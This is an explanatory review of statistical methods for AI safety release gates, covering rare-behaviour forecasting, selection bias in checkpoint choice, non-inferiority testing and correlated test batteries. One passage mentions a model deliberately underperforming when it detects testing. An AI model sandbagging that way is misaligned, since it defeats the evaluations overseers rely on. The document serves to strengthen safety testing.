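Some harmful behavior is so rare that a test may miss it, though it will still occur when millions of people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict it from a small test. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of queries, and for each one measure the probability that the model responds with the harmful behavior.
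2. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. For many distributions, the most extreme scores lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

For example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% each succeed with a probability p of at least 1 in 1,000, and the top 0.1% with at least 1 in 100. Each tenfold increase in rarity then multiplies −log p by two-thirds. Extending the line gives thresholds of 4.6% for the top 0.01% of queries and 13% for the top 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 queries should succeed about 13% of the time, compared with 1% for the worst query in the test.

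Jones and colleagues tested the method with automatically written requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They mostly measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating and checking many answers.

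The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. Still, a few enormous errors among many good forecasts make a very strict gate untrustworthy.

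The direction of the error depended on the statistical method. The straight-line method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores, underestimated it in 72%, because it extrapolated from typical queries rather than from the worst ones. A developer using the simpler method would tend to be too optimistic about every model it tested.

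*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) studies repeated attempts at the same problem. The chance of at least one success in k attempts follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of several developers approves a dangerous system. An attack that works on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing every time in a 100-attempt test. But it has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts, and will almost certainly work at least once in 10,000.

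A common way to predict success over many attempts is to plot the results for small numbers of attempts (k) and extend the line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on such a plot aren't independent, because they come from the same samples, and that some are much noisier than others. The pattern at small k can also differ from the pattern at larger k. Another method puts too much weight on very low success rates, so it tends to underestimate the risk when success means harm.

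Their own method assumes that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It estimates the curve's shape from the numbers of successes and failures, and can make more attempts at the hardest problems. They compared its predictions with the results of 10,000 attempts at each problem, and it did as well as or better than the earlier methods.

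Both papers leave out attackers who learn. Jones and colleagues assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Kazdan and colleagues assume that each attempt at a problem has the same chance of success as the last. Someone who changes the prompt after every refusal breaks both assumptions and would probably succeed more often than either method predicts.

### Why tests tend to give a lower bound

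Testing a finished model avoids the problems of extrapolation. The score still has some random noise, but a more serious problem is that most other errors lead to underestimates. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, whereas failing may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The first team's result was accurate for its own setup but far below what the model could do.

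Later fine-tuning or better scaffolding has the same effect, because it adds abilities after the developer has decided. A model might also deliberately underperform if it can detect that it is being tested.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that, with current methods, no amount of testing can establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, where testers need only do better than the attackers. Testers can have advantages such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or the freedom to train it further. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

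Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of this. They put danger on a single scale, and the estimate is the highest level that any test detects. No test can detect more than the true level, so the estimate is never too high. The function r(u) describes how sensitive the tests are at level u. The chance that the estimate falls below a threshold is then:

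e^(−area under r between the threshold and the true danger)

Suppose the tests are equally sensitive everywhere, with r = 1/6 per point. The estimate is then 6 points too low on average, and its error also has a standard deviation of 6, as in the worked example. The table shows the chance that a dangerous model passes a gate at 50:

| True danger | Worked example | Bova and colleagues' model | Same model, after adding 6 points to every estimate |
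|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 31% | 61% | 22% |
| 56 | 16% | 37% | 14% |
| 62 | 2% | 14% | 5% |

The one-sided errors let dangerous models pass far more often. Even if a developer knew the average shortfall and added it to every estimate, a model at 62 would still pass more than twice as often as in the worked example, because large underestimates are more common than with normal errors.

Gaps in the tests are worse. If no test works between 45 and 60, r is zero there, and a model at 56 never gets an estimate above 45. It always passes, however many times the developer repeats the existing tests. The same thing happens when models become more capable than the hardest test can measure, and the underestimate then grows by one point for each point they gain. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for much more severe dangers. Their analysis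 is theoretical, and they say that r will usually be difficult to measure for real tests. It also leaves out false alarms, which real tests can produce.

### Which errors candidates share

The effect of these errors on a go/no-go decision depends on whether they are the same for every candidate. The same source of error can be shared in one comparison and candidate-specific in another:

| Source of error | Mostly shared if | Mostly candidate-specific if |
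|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula for the loss | the candidates are the same size | they differ in size |
| Luck in the small runs | all forecasts use the same small runs | each candidate has its own |
| Unstable link between loss and scores | they have the same training data | they have different data |
| Poor proxy for danger | they have a similar mix of skills | they have different strengths |
| Weak elicitation | the testers' tools suit them equally well | the tools suit some better than others |
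| Too few samples of a rare behavior | they face the same queries and respond alike | they face different queries |

This sorting is based on how each error arises, and researchers haven't measured the shares. The row about training data has some support. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models with the same loss have the same capabilities when trained on the same data, even if their size and architecture differ. Checkpoints from one run are therefore likely to share many of their errors, while runs with different data mixes will share fewer.

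Only candidate-specific error can change which candidate has the lowest forecast, but shared error still matters at a gate, because the threshold stays where it is. Suppose the candidates' average true danger is 60 and half of the error variance is shared, so the shared part has a standard deviation of about 4 points. The developer doesn't know its value, and all the candidates get the same one:

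| Shared error | Candidates that pass | Average underestimate among them | Their average true danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 6% | about 0 | 46.0 |
| 0 | 13% | 3.2 | 48.6 |
| −4 | 25% | 6.5 | 51.1 |
| −8 | 41% | 9.9 | 53.3 |

With a shared error of −4, about twice as many candidates pass as with no shared error, and the average true danger of those that pass is above the threshold. Assessing more candidates doesn't help, because they all share the error. The developer also can't find the error by comparing its forecasts with one another, because a generation of models that all look 4 points safer than they are would produce the same forecasts as one that really is 4 points safer.

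Shared error can also become candidate-specific if it grows with the distance of the forecast. The ordinary scaling law for GSM8K predicted a score 13 points too low for the largest Delphi model, but its error must have been much smaller for the small models, which got at most about 2% right. If a developer used such a law to forecast the danger of planned runs of different sizes, it would underestimate the danger of the largest run the most. That run would probably also be the most useful, and so the one the developer most wanted to approve.

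## How large the bias is when checkpoints are selected on test scores

The underestimates calculated so far depend on an assumed forecast error. Researchers can measure the bias directly by choosing a model version based on its score on one set of test items, then scoring it again on items not used in the choice. Nearly all such experiments select for high accuracy on ordinary tasks, so the bias makes the original score too high. The bias ranges from about 1 point to more than 20 and depends heavily on how many items the researchers used to choose.

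### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang ran the most detailed of these experiments, using open language models from the Qwen family. The models had three tasks: sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77) and solving GSM8K math problems. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction and went through 20 rounds:

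1. The model sees its current instruction and four examples it got wrong, and writes four new versions.
2. The researchers score each version on a set of selection items, which stays the same for the whole run.
3. If the best of the four scores higher than the current instruction, it becomes the new one.

They also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points, for 16, 64 or 256 selection items:

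| Model size and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

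When checkpoints were selected on 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points when they were selected on 256. On Banking77, scores on the 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points over a run, while real accuracy fell slightly.

The bias remains even when selection starts from a competent instruction. In one such case, with a newer model and selection on 16 items, scores appeared to rise by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

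### The noise in a single round

Hu and Tang explain the size of the bias with a model of one round. The measured gain is the new version's score minus the current version's, so only items that exactly one version gets right affect it. The variance of the measured gain was about 0.03 to 0.2 per item. At a variance of 0.1 per item, the measured gain has a standard deviation of 7.9 points with 16 items (the square root of 0.1 ÷ 16) and 2.0 points with 256.

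Part of this error is shared, because all four new versions are compared with the same current instruction on the same items. The candidate-specific part, which the best-of-K formula uses, made up 44% to 60% of the variance. With 16 items, the model predicts that the top-scoring version of the four will look 6.0 points better than it is. Requiring that version to beat the current instruction as well raises the figure to 9.0, because it excludes winners whose scores were unluckily low. A developer that picks the checkpoint with the lowest danger score and then applies a gate to it combines the same two kinds of selection.

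In the 72 replacements that happened in the first round, the average overstatement was close to these predictions:

| Selection items | Observed overstatement | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The predictions fit individual tasks less well. With 16 items, the observed figure was 12.9 points on Banking77, where the prediction was 7.0, and 1.9 points for the smaller model on TREC, where the prediction was 5.9. Each of these averages covers only four to six replacements. Hu and Tang made the comparison after the runs had finished, although they had fixed the predictive model's assumptions about real gains beforehand, using separate pilot runs.

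### The predictions that failed

Hu and Tang wrote down five predictions before the main runs. The best-supported prediction was that the gap between final score and held-out accuracy would shrink with more selection items. The gap did shrink in all four settings, though on Banking77 the result was just short of statistical significance.

Selecting on more items led to larger real gains on TREC but not on GSM8K. In earlier runs, selecting on 16 items had seemed to make the model worse at Banking77, but only four of the eight new runs lost accuracy, and the average loss was 0.6 points. Two stricter acceptance rules did not improve on keeping whichever instruction scored higher. The first, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs, ended 2.1 points lower on average with 16 items. The second chose a winner on half of the items and kept it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other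 half. It ended 1.6 points lower on average. Neither difference was statistically significant.

That last result is less discouraging for safety than for accuracy. With 16 items, the simple rule accepted 69 rewrites across all runs, 19 of which lowered held-out accuracy. The rule with a confirmation step accepted 31, 5 of which lowered it. The confirmation step reduced the number of bad acceptances but also rejected many real improvements. That is a poor trade if the goal is accuracy, but it may be a good one if a bad acceptance means releasing a dangerous model.

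### Reusing the same items

Bias builds up when a developer keeps changing a model and retesting it on the same items, because part of the gain from each accepted change is luck. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 items, the current instruction's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. These figures exclude any advantage the starting instruction happened to have on those items.

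The buildup may slow down because an instruction that won partly by luck is harder to beat on the items where it was lucky. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With 16 items, replacements of an already selected instruction overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model would predict on fresh items. Lock-in may also have improved the final result. When Hu and Tang ran a small test with 64 new items every round instead of reusing the old ones, the runs accepted twice as many rewrites, a larger share of which were harmful, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence because it comes from three runs in a single setting.

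Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, prove that reusing test items can be a dependable safeguard under certain conditions. They consider a developer that picks the best of several models on a set of items, trains it further and compares the new version with the old one on the same items. Luck in the selection inflates the old version's score, which makes the new version look worse by comparison, so the chance of accepting an update that is no better stays within the test's stated limit, such as 5%. Reuse also requires fewer evaluations because the old version already has its scores, so 256 new evaluations allow 256 comparisons instead of 128.

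The proof requires the training recipe, data and random seeds for every possible update to be fixed independently of the selection results. A developer that designs the next round of training around the items a model failed doesn't meet this condition.

Lock-in makes bad replacements less likely, but it doesn't correct a bad first choice. If a model passed because its score underestimated its danger, a safer successor may look no better on the same items, and the developer then keeps the more dangerous model.

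Automatic tools for improving instructions have the same problem. One of them, GEPA, returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. With 16 validation items, it appeared to gain 18.8 points on Banking77 but really gained 1.2. When Hu and Tang restarted it from its own best result, it appeared to gain another 25 points on each of TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

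*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found similar failures. In one run, an apparent gain of 6.0 points fell to 0.4 on a separate test. According to the study's reference calculation, chance alone would usually have produced an apparent gain larger than 6.0 points. In another run, the optimizer SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits. That edit raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776 but lowered the held-out score by 3.22 points.

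Testing on a small number of fresh items can remove this bias. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items that had played no part in selection, which took about a tenth of the resources used for the run. The estimated gain was then right on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. They also tried shrinking each accepted gain according to the noise in the run, which needs no extra tests. This removed most of the average bias but left errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points in individual settings, because shrinkage can't correct an error that all the candidates share.

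A developer that will repeat a whole search may care more about how well the search works in general than about one winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates this by repeatedly splitting a separate pool of items, using one part to weight a fixed shortlist of versions and the other to score the result. In the paper's experiments, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default setup.

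### Checkpoints from ordinary training

Rewritten instructions are only a rough stand-in for checkpoints. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 1,038 real checkpoints from 75 fine-tuning runs. For each run, they split the test items in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with 200 different splits.

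The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was bias. The bias was small in absolute terms, probably because each half had at least 250 items and the checkpoints in a run scored similarly, with a typical gap of 3.5 points between best and worst.

Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation items didn't clearly help either. The checkpoint that was most accurate on about 300 of these items was on average 0.01 points better than the final one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.35. A developer that picks the safest-looking of many similar checkpoints could likewise get a lower danger score without getting a safer model.

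The bias can be larger when the test is small. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes choosing checkpoints of a search agent with about 36 questions per dataset. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on one set of trivia questions and 41.7% on another. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower. Nearby checkpoints changed rank, but the best version of the agent still ranked first.

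Drops of this size are unsurprising, since a score near 50% on 36 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way. But selection may not explain the whole drop. A later test of the same version, also with 500 questions per dataset, gave an overall score of 23.1%, compared with 30.8% in the earlier test. Verma hasn't resolved the discrepancy, and lists differences in how the tests extracted answers or retrieved documents among the possible causes.

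### When outsiders see only the winner

A developer can correct for selection because it knows how many versions it tried, which outsiders usually don't know. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses Meta as its reference case. Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform before a release. Someone who sees only the winning score can't tell how many variants were tested or how similar they were.

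Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants would undermine each published lead over a rival, rather than trying to correct the score. Beyond that number, the lead is no longer good evidence that the company has a better model. The number depends on how correlated the variants' scores are, since near-copies offer few extra chances of a lucky high score. In their examples, 27 correlated variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

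The correlation is hard to estimate even with full access to the models. In one family of fine-tuned models, it was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all test items, but 0.46 for the average of two benchmarks used to rank the models. The smaller benchmark had about 9% of the items but produced 91% of the noise in the average. A danger score that averages a long quiz with a few laboratory tasks could be noisy for the same reason. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark as the random units, the correlation rose to 0.92.

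Under this method, 391 of 394 comparisons between neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard had gaps too small to support the ranking, even if nobody had tried any hidden variants. The top model's lead on one version of the leaderboard was good evidence by ordinary standards. But with 27 hidden variants, it would remain good evidence only if the variants' scores had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for other estimated quantities.

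Correcting a winner's score doesn't necessarily show which model is better. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulates two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The correction reduces the inflation in the winner's score, but the models remain hard to rank because each score has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

In the worked example, the lowest of 27 forecasts would be about 7 points too low, whereas a single forecast with no selection would be right on average. To judge how biased the score is, a regulator that receives a danger score for one released model would therefore need to know how many candidates the developer tested, how similar they were and whether it used the results to design new ones. Yang and Chen's guarantee doesn't cover candidates designed in response to test results.

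### From accuracy to danger

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) comes closer to a safety gate because it selects models for low harm. It used records of how 44 models responded to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. It repeatedly chose the model with the lowest rate of harmful output on some categories and checked that model's rate on the others.

The chosen model produced harmful output for 11.3% of the new requests on average. In every group of new requests, at least one of the 44 models produced no harmful output, so someone who chose the safest model and scored it on the same group would have reported a rate of zero. Over all 393 requests, the safest model had a rate of 3.3%.

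Most of the 11.3-point gap seems to come from the change of category. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, the gap was about 3 points. Testing on fresh items of the same kind can therefore miss much of the problem if a model is safe against familiar threats but not new ones. The experiment also measured harmful answers, not dangerous abilities.

Selecting checkpoints for low danger scores biases those scores downward rather than upward, and having more items still helps, but the sizes of these effects don't carry over. Success on a hard dangerous task may be rare, and because scores can't go below zero, the score of a model that succeeds 10% of the time can't be more than 10 points too low. If the limit is 5%, though, an error of a few points can still decide whether the model passes. Held-out items can't correct errors that affect every item, such as weak elicitation.

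Suppose a developer has eight checkpoints, each of which really succeeds at 10% of a certain kind of dangerous task. It tests each checkpoint once on every item, keeps the one with the lowest score and proceeds if that score is below 5%. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the results are:

| Test items | Average lowest score | Underestimate | One given checkpoint passes | At least one of eight passes |
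|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9% | 8.1 points | 12% | 65% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 4.1 points | 2% | 17% |
| 500 | 8.1% | 1.9 points | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

With 20 items, a checkpoint passes only if it fails every task. All eight checkpoints have a true success rate of 10%, twice the limit, but there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. The chance is the same for a developer that starts with one model and tries seven changes that make no real difference. On 20 new items, the chosen checkpoint would score 10% on average and have a 12% chance of failing every task again.

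Real checkpoints tested on the same items would share some of their errors. In the extreme case where all eight give identical results, the chance that at least one passes falls from 65% to 12%.

The checkpoints may also differ in their true success rates. If four succeed 5% of the time and four 15%, the lowest score on 20 items averages 0.7%, and the chosen checkpoint's true rate averages 6.0% if the developer breaks ties at random. Selection therefore lowers the true rate from the overall average of 10%, but by much less than it lowers the score. Ties at zero are common with so few items. If the developer breaks them by choosing the most useful of the tied checkpoints, and the more dangerous checkpoints are also more useful, the average true rate rises to 7.1%.

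## How release tests clear harmful models, and how to test soundly

A developer might release a model because a test found no evidence of harm, or because a test showed that any harm is below a limit. A poor test makes it easier to find no evidence of harm but harder to show that any harm is below the limit.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare the two in a simple case. A developer wants to replace its existing model and will accept a drop of up to 0.05 in a score where higher is better. The new model's true score is 0.20 lower, and the measured change has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10.

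Under a no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases the new model unless the drop is significantly larger than 0.05. At the usual 5% level, the measured drop must exceed about 0.21 (0.05 + 1.645 × 0.10) to block release. A model that is really 0.20 worse will show a smaller drop than that, and be released, with probability 0.558. A non-inferiority rule, which drug trials also use, requires evidence that the drop is smaller than 0.05. To pass, the same model's measured score would have to rise by more than about 0.11, which has probability 0.00083.

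Both rules allow for noise, but in opposite directions. The same formulas give these chances of releasing the harmful model when the test is more or less noisy:

| Standard deviation of the error | No-detected-harm rule | Non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | under 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 81% | 0.8% |
| So large that the test is useless | 95% | 5% |

A developer that follows the no-detected-harm rule can therefore improve a harmful model's chances by testing it less.

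The gates in the worked example follow neither rule, because they compare the forecast itself with the threshold of 50. With a forecast error of 6 points, the three approaches compare as follows:

| The developer proceeds if | Highest forecast allowed | Candidate at 56 passes | Candidate at 44 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| danger is not significantly above 50 | 59.9 | 74% | 99.6% |
| the forecast is below 50 | 50 | 16% | 84% |
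| danger is significantly below 50 | 40.1 | 0.4% | 26% |

The strictest rule stops nearly every candidate at 56, but it also stops about three-quarters of the candidates at 44, which are safe.

The rule gives any candidate over the threshold at most a 5% chance of passing, but more than 5% of the candidates that pass may be over the threshold. If the pool's average true danger is 60, only about 2% of candidates pass the gate at 40.1, and about one in six of those is over 50. Estimating that share requires a Bayesian adjustment that takes the pool into account.

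### When a study finds no significant difference

Studies of dangerous capabilities can lead to the same mistake. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. On a preliminary pipetting task, the language-model group took 22% less time on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). The 95% confidence interval ran from about 70% less time to 25% more, so the model could have helped a lot, hindered modestly or had no effect. The result therefore couldn't support a claim that the model makes little difference to this task.

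*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests for studies of this kind. In such a test, researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and claim safety only if the data rule out effects that large. The paper also recommends making studies big enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

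Zhang and colleagues also warn about corrections for multiple testing. Someone who runs many tests will get some significant results by luck, so statisticians often demand stronger evidence from each one. In tests for harm, this makes real harm easier to miss. Their simulated model performed slightly worse than allowed in one area and better than the old model in all the others. Under the no-detected-harm rule, with the standard correction for the number of areas, the developer released this model in 92.7% of trials with one area and 99.7% with 32. Under the non-inferiority rule, the developer released it in less than 3% of trials in both cases.

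The non-inferiority rule needs no correction for the number of areas tested if the model must pass in all of them. A model that is harmful in biology, for example, can be released only if it passes the biology test, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many other tests there are.

### What a clean result can prove

For a test that counts harmful outputs, the best possible result is zero. If the true rate of harm is p and the n prompts are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this formula to find how many prompts are needed to keep that chance below 5%:

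| True rate of harm | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 such requests would still have a 59% chance of giving no harmful responses on a test of that size. From that result, a developer could claim with 95% confidence only that the model's rate of harmful responses is below about 1 in 174.

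Test prompts are also rarely independent, because their writers often produce many variations on one template. If each template has 25 variations and the correlation between their results is 0.1, each prompt counts as about 0.29 of an independent one. A test that would need 2,995 independent prompts then needs roughly 10,000.

Kaur counts a day of attacks by an expert who adapts each attempt to the last as one trial, not a hundred. One trial can still be strong evidence if it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Suppose an expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because the expert counts trivial successes, a failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the success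 rate against dangerous models, a developer needs a model that it knows has the dangerous ability. Kaur says that developers often build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

### Searching for a candidate that passes

A test that is sound for one model becomes unsound when a developer runs it on many and releases any that passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer using a non-inferiority test with a 5% error rate on up to 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the allowed drop. With 100 candidates and no correction for multiple testing, the developer found a harmful model to release in 97.5% of trials.

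The formula for several developers judging one system also applies to one developer judging several systems. If each candidate has about a 3.6% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 1 − 0.964^100, or about 97.5%. The simulated candidates had independent errors, so this chance would rise less with each added candidate if the candidates were similar checkpoints from one run.

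The remedy has four steps:

1. Search as widely as necessary on development data. Then freeze the candidates, the limit and the testing plan.
2. Test the frozen candidates on fresh items that played no part in the search.
3. Make sure that the chance of approving any harmful candidate, across the whole set, stays within the error allowance.
4. Release a candidate that passes. If none does, keep the existing model and end the attempt.

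The simplest way to carry out the third step is to freeze only one candidate and give it the full 5% allowance. A developer that wants to test several candidates can divide the allowance equally among them. This is called the Bonferroni correction. With 100 candidates, each gets 0.05%. In the simulation, this cut harmful releases from 97.5% to 3.0%. The correction works whether or not the candidates' errors are correlated, although it is stricter than necessary when they are.

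Testing candidates in a fixed order avoids dividing the 5% error allowance among them. The developer ranks the candidates before seeing any results on the fresh items, tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. Suppose there are five candidates and the third is the first harmful one. The developer can't approve any harmful candidate without first approving the third, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This limit holds for any order, but an early failure leaves any safe candidates later in the order unapproved.

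In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) developed a general version of these methods for tuning prediction systems. They proved that the user may pick any candidate the procedure approves, for any reason, even using the same data again. The 5% limit applies to the chance that the approved set contains *any* harmful candidate, so the chance of picking a harmful one is also at most 5%.

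A developer choosing the most useful model under a danger limit could start testing with the model it expects to be safest, rather than testing from most to least useful until one passes. It would then work toward the more useful and more dangerous models until one fails, and release the most useful model that passed before the failure.

The fourth step is easy to break. A developer whose candidate fails will want to fix it and try again, and repeated attempts are another search. If every candidate is just over the limit and has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who tests ten has a 40% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. Zhang and colleagues therefore require either that each attempt use new data and a share of an overall error allowance, or that the developer make a valid plan for repeated testing in advance. Keeping the existing model is a safe fallback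 only if that model is acceptable. For a first release in a dangerous field, the fallback is to release nothing.

### Using the same data to choose and to test

Fresh test items can be scarce, especially when experts have to write them. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents a method that lets a developer choose models and evaluate them on the same data. The method uses e-values, a measure of evidence. If the hypothesis being tested is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 or more. One way to get an e-value is to divide ½ by the square root of a p-value, the chance of evidence at least this strong if the hypothesis is true.

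The method gives upper and lower bounds for each chosen model. These bounds are wider when the pool is larger or the developer keeps fewer models, and they are valid however the developer chose the models. In an experiment with 43 ways of running a language model that writes database queries, Farzaneh and Simeone kept 30 and had only 50 examples for evaluation. Their method guaranteed a higher level of performance than splitting the examples between choosing and testing.

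The e-value method isn't always better than splitting the data. By their formula, if a developer chooses one of 16 candidates and accepts a 5% error rate, the e-value bounds are narrower only when a split would leave less than 38% of the data for the fresh test. In this example, the e-value bounds are also about 22% wider than those from a Bonferroni correction on the full data. E-values are more competitive when a developer keeps many models from a large pool.

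But the guarantee limits only the average share of chosen models with wrong bounds, so it is weaker when a developer keeps many models. If a developer keeps 20 models and one has a wrong bound, the share is only 5%, but that model may be the one that looks both useful and safe. A developer that will release one model should either apply the method to that final choice alone or use a method that covers the whole set.

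### The price in test items and rejected models

In the worked example, the Bonferroni correction lowers the highest acceptable result as the number of candidates rises. This table shows how often one particular safe candidate, with a true danger of 44, would then pass:

| Candidates tested | Highest result allowed, error of 6 | Candidate at 44 passes | Highest result allowed, error of 3 | Candidate at 44 passes |
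|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.1 | 26% | 45.1 | 64% |
| 4 | 36.6 | 11% | 43.3 | 40% |
| 16 | 33.6 | 4% | 41.8 | 23% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 1% | 40.1 | 10% |

If all of the error comes from the limited number of test items, halving the error takes four times as many items. Searching widely on development data and then testing one candidate usually takes much less work than testing every candidate to this standard.

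The same trade-off applies to the eight checkpoints whose success rate on dangerous tasks had to be below 5%. A developer can show this for one checkpoint, with 95% confidence, if the checkpoint fails all of 59 items. If all eight were just over the limit and had independent errors, there would be a 33% chance that at least one failed all 59 and was wrongly cleared. Dividing the 5% allowance for wrongly clearing a checkpoint by eight raises the requirement to 99 items. But a safe checkpoint with a success rate of 1% would fail all 99 only 37% of the time, so the developer would usually reject it. With 500 items, the rule could allow about a dozen successes, and the safe checkpoint would almost always pass.

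Requiring a model to be safe in many areas can also fail a model that should pass, even without a correction. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model slightly better than its predecessor in every area. With 512 items per area, it passed 96% of the time with one area, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. With 2,048 items per area, it almost always passed.

They also tried the procedure on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, allowing accuracy on each digit to drop by up to 3 percentage points. With only about 36 test images per digit, the margin of error was 41 points, so even a perfect new network would have failed. The procedure kept the old network in all ten attempts, including five in which further training had raised average accuracy. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 6,658 images per digit. The formula behind that figure is cautious and ignores how similar the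 two networks' answers are, so a more specialized test might need far fewer.

Testing both models on the same items can reduce the noise in the difference between their scores, because an item that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. In an example Zhang and colleagues constructed to show this, using the same items reduced the variance of the difference by a factor of 201, though the reduction would usually be smaller for real models.

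### Batteries of correlated tests

Developers rarely rely on a single test. How much safety they gain by requiring a model to pass several depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates the effect for a pool of 1,000 unacceptable models and 10 acceptable ones. An unacceptable model passes each test 30% of the time, and an acceptable one passes 95% of the time. The goal is for a model that passes every test to have a 99% chance of being acceptable.

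If the tests are independent, eight are enough. The expected number of unacceptable models that pass all eight is 1,000 × 0.3^8, or 0.07. For acceptable models it is 10 × 0.95^8, or 6.6. About 99% of the models that pass are therefore acceptable, and the gate keeps 66% of the acceptable ones. Correlation between the tests makes both figures worse:

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed | Acceptable models kept |
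|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

In Pollanen's model, some flaws are hard for every test to detect. At a correlation of 0.5, about 22 of the 1,000 unacceptable models have at least a 90% chance of passing each test, compared with an average of 30%. Eight tests will miss many of these 22, and each extra test catches only a few more while giving acceptable models another chance to fail.

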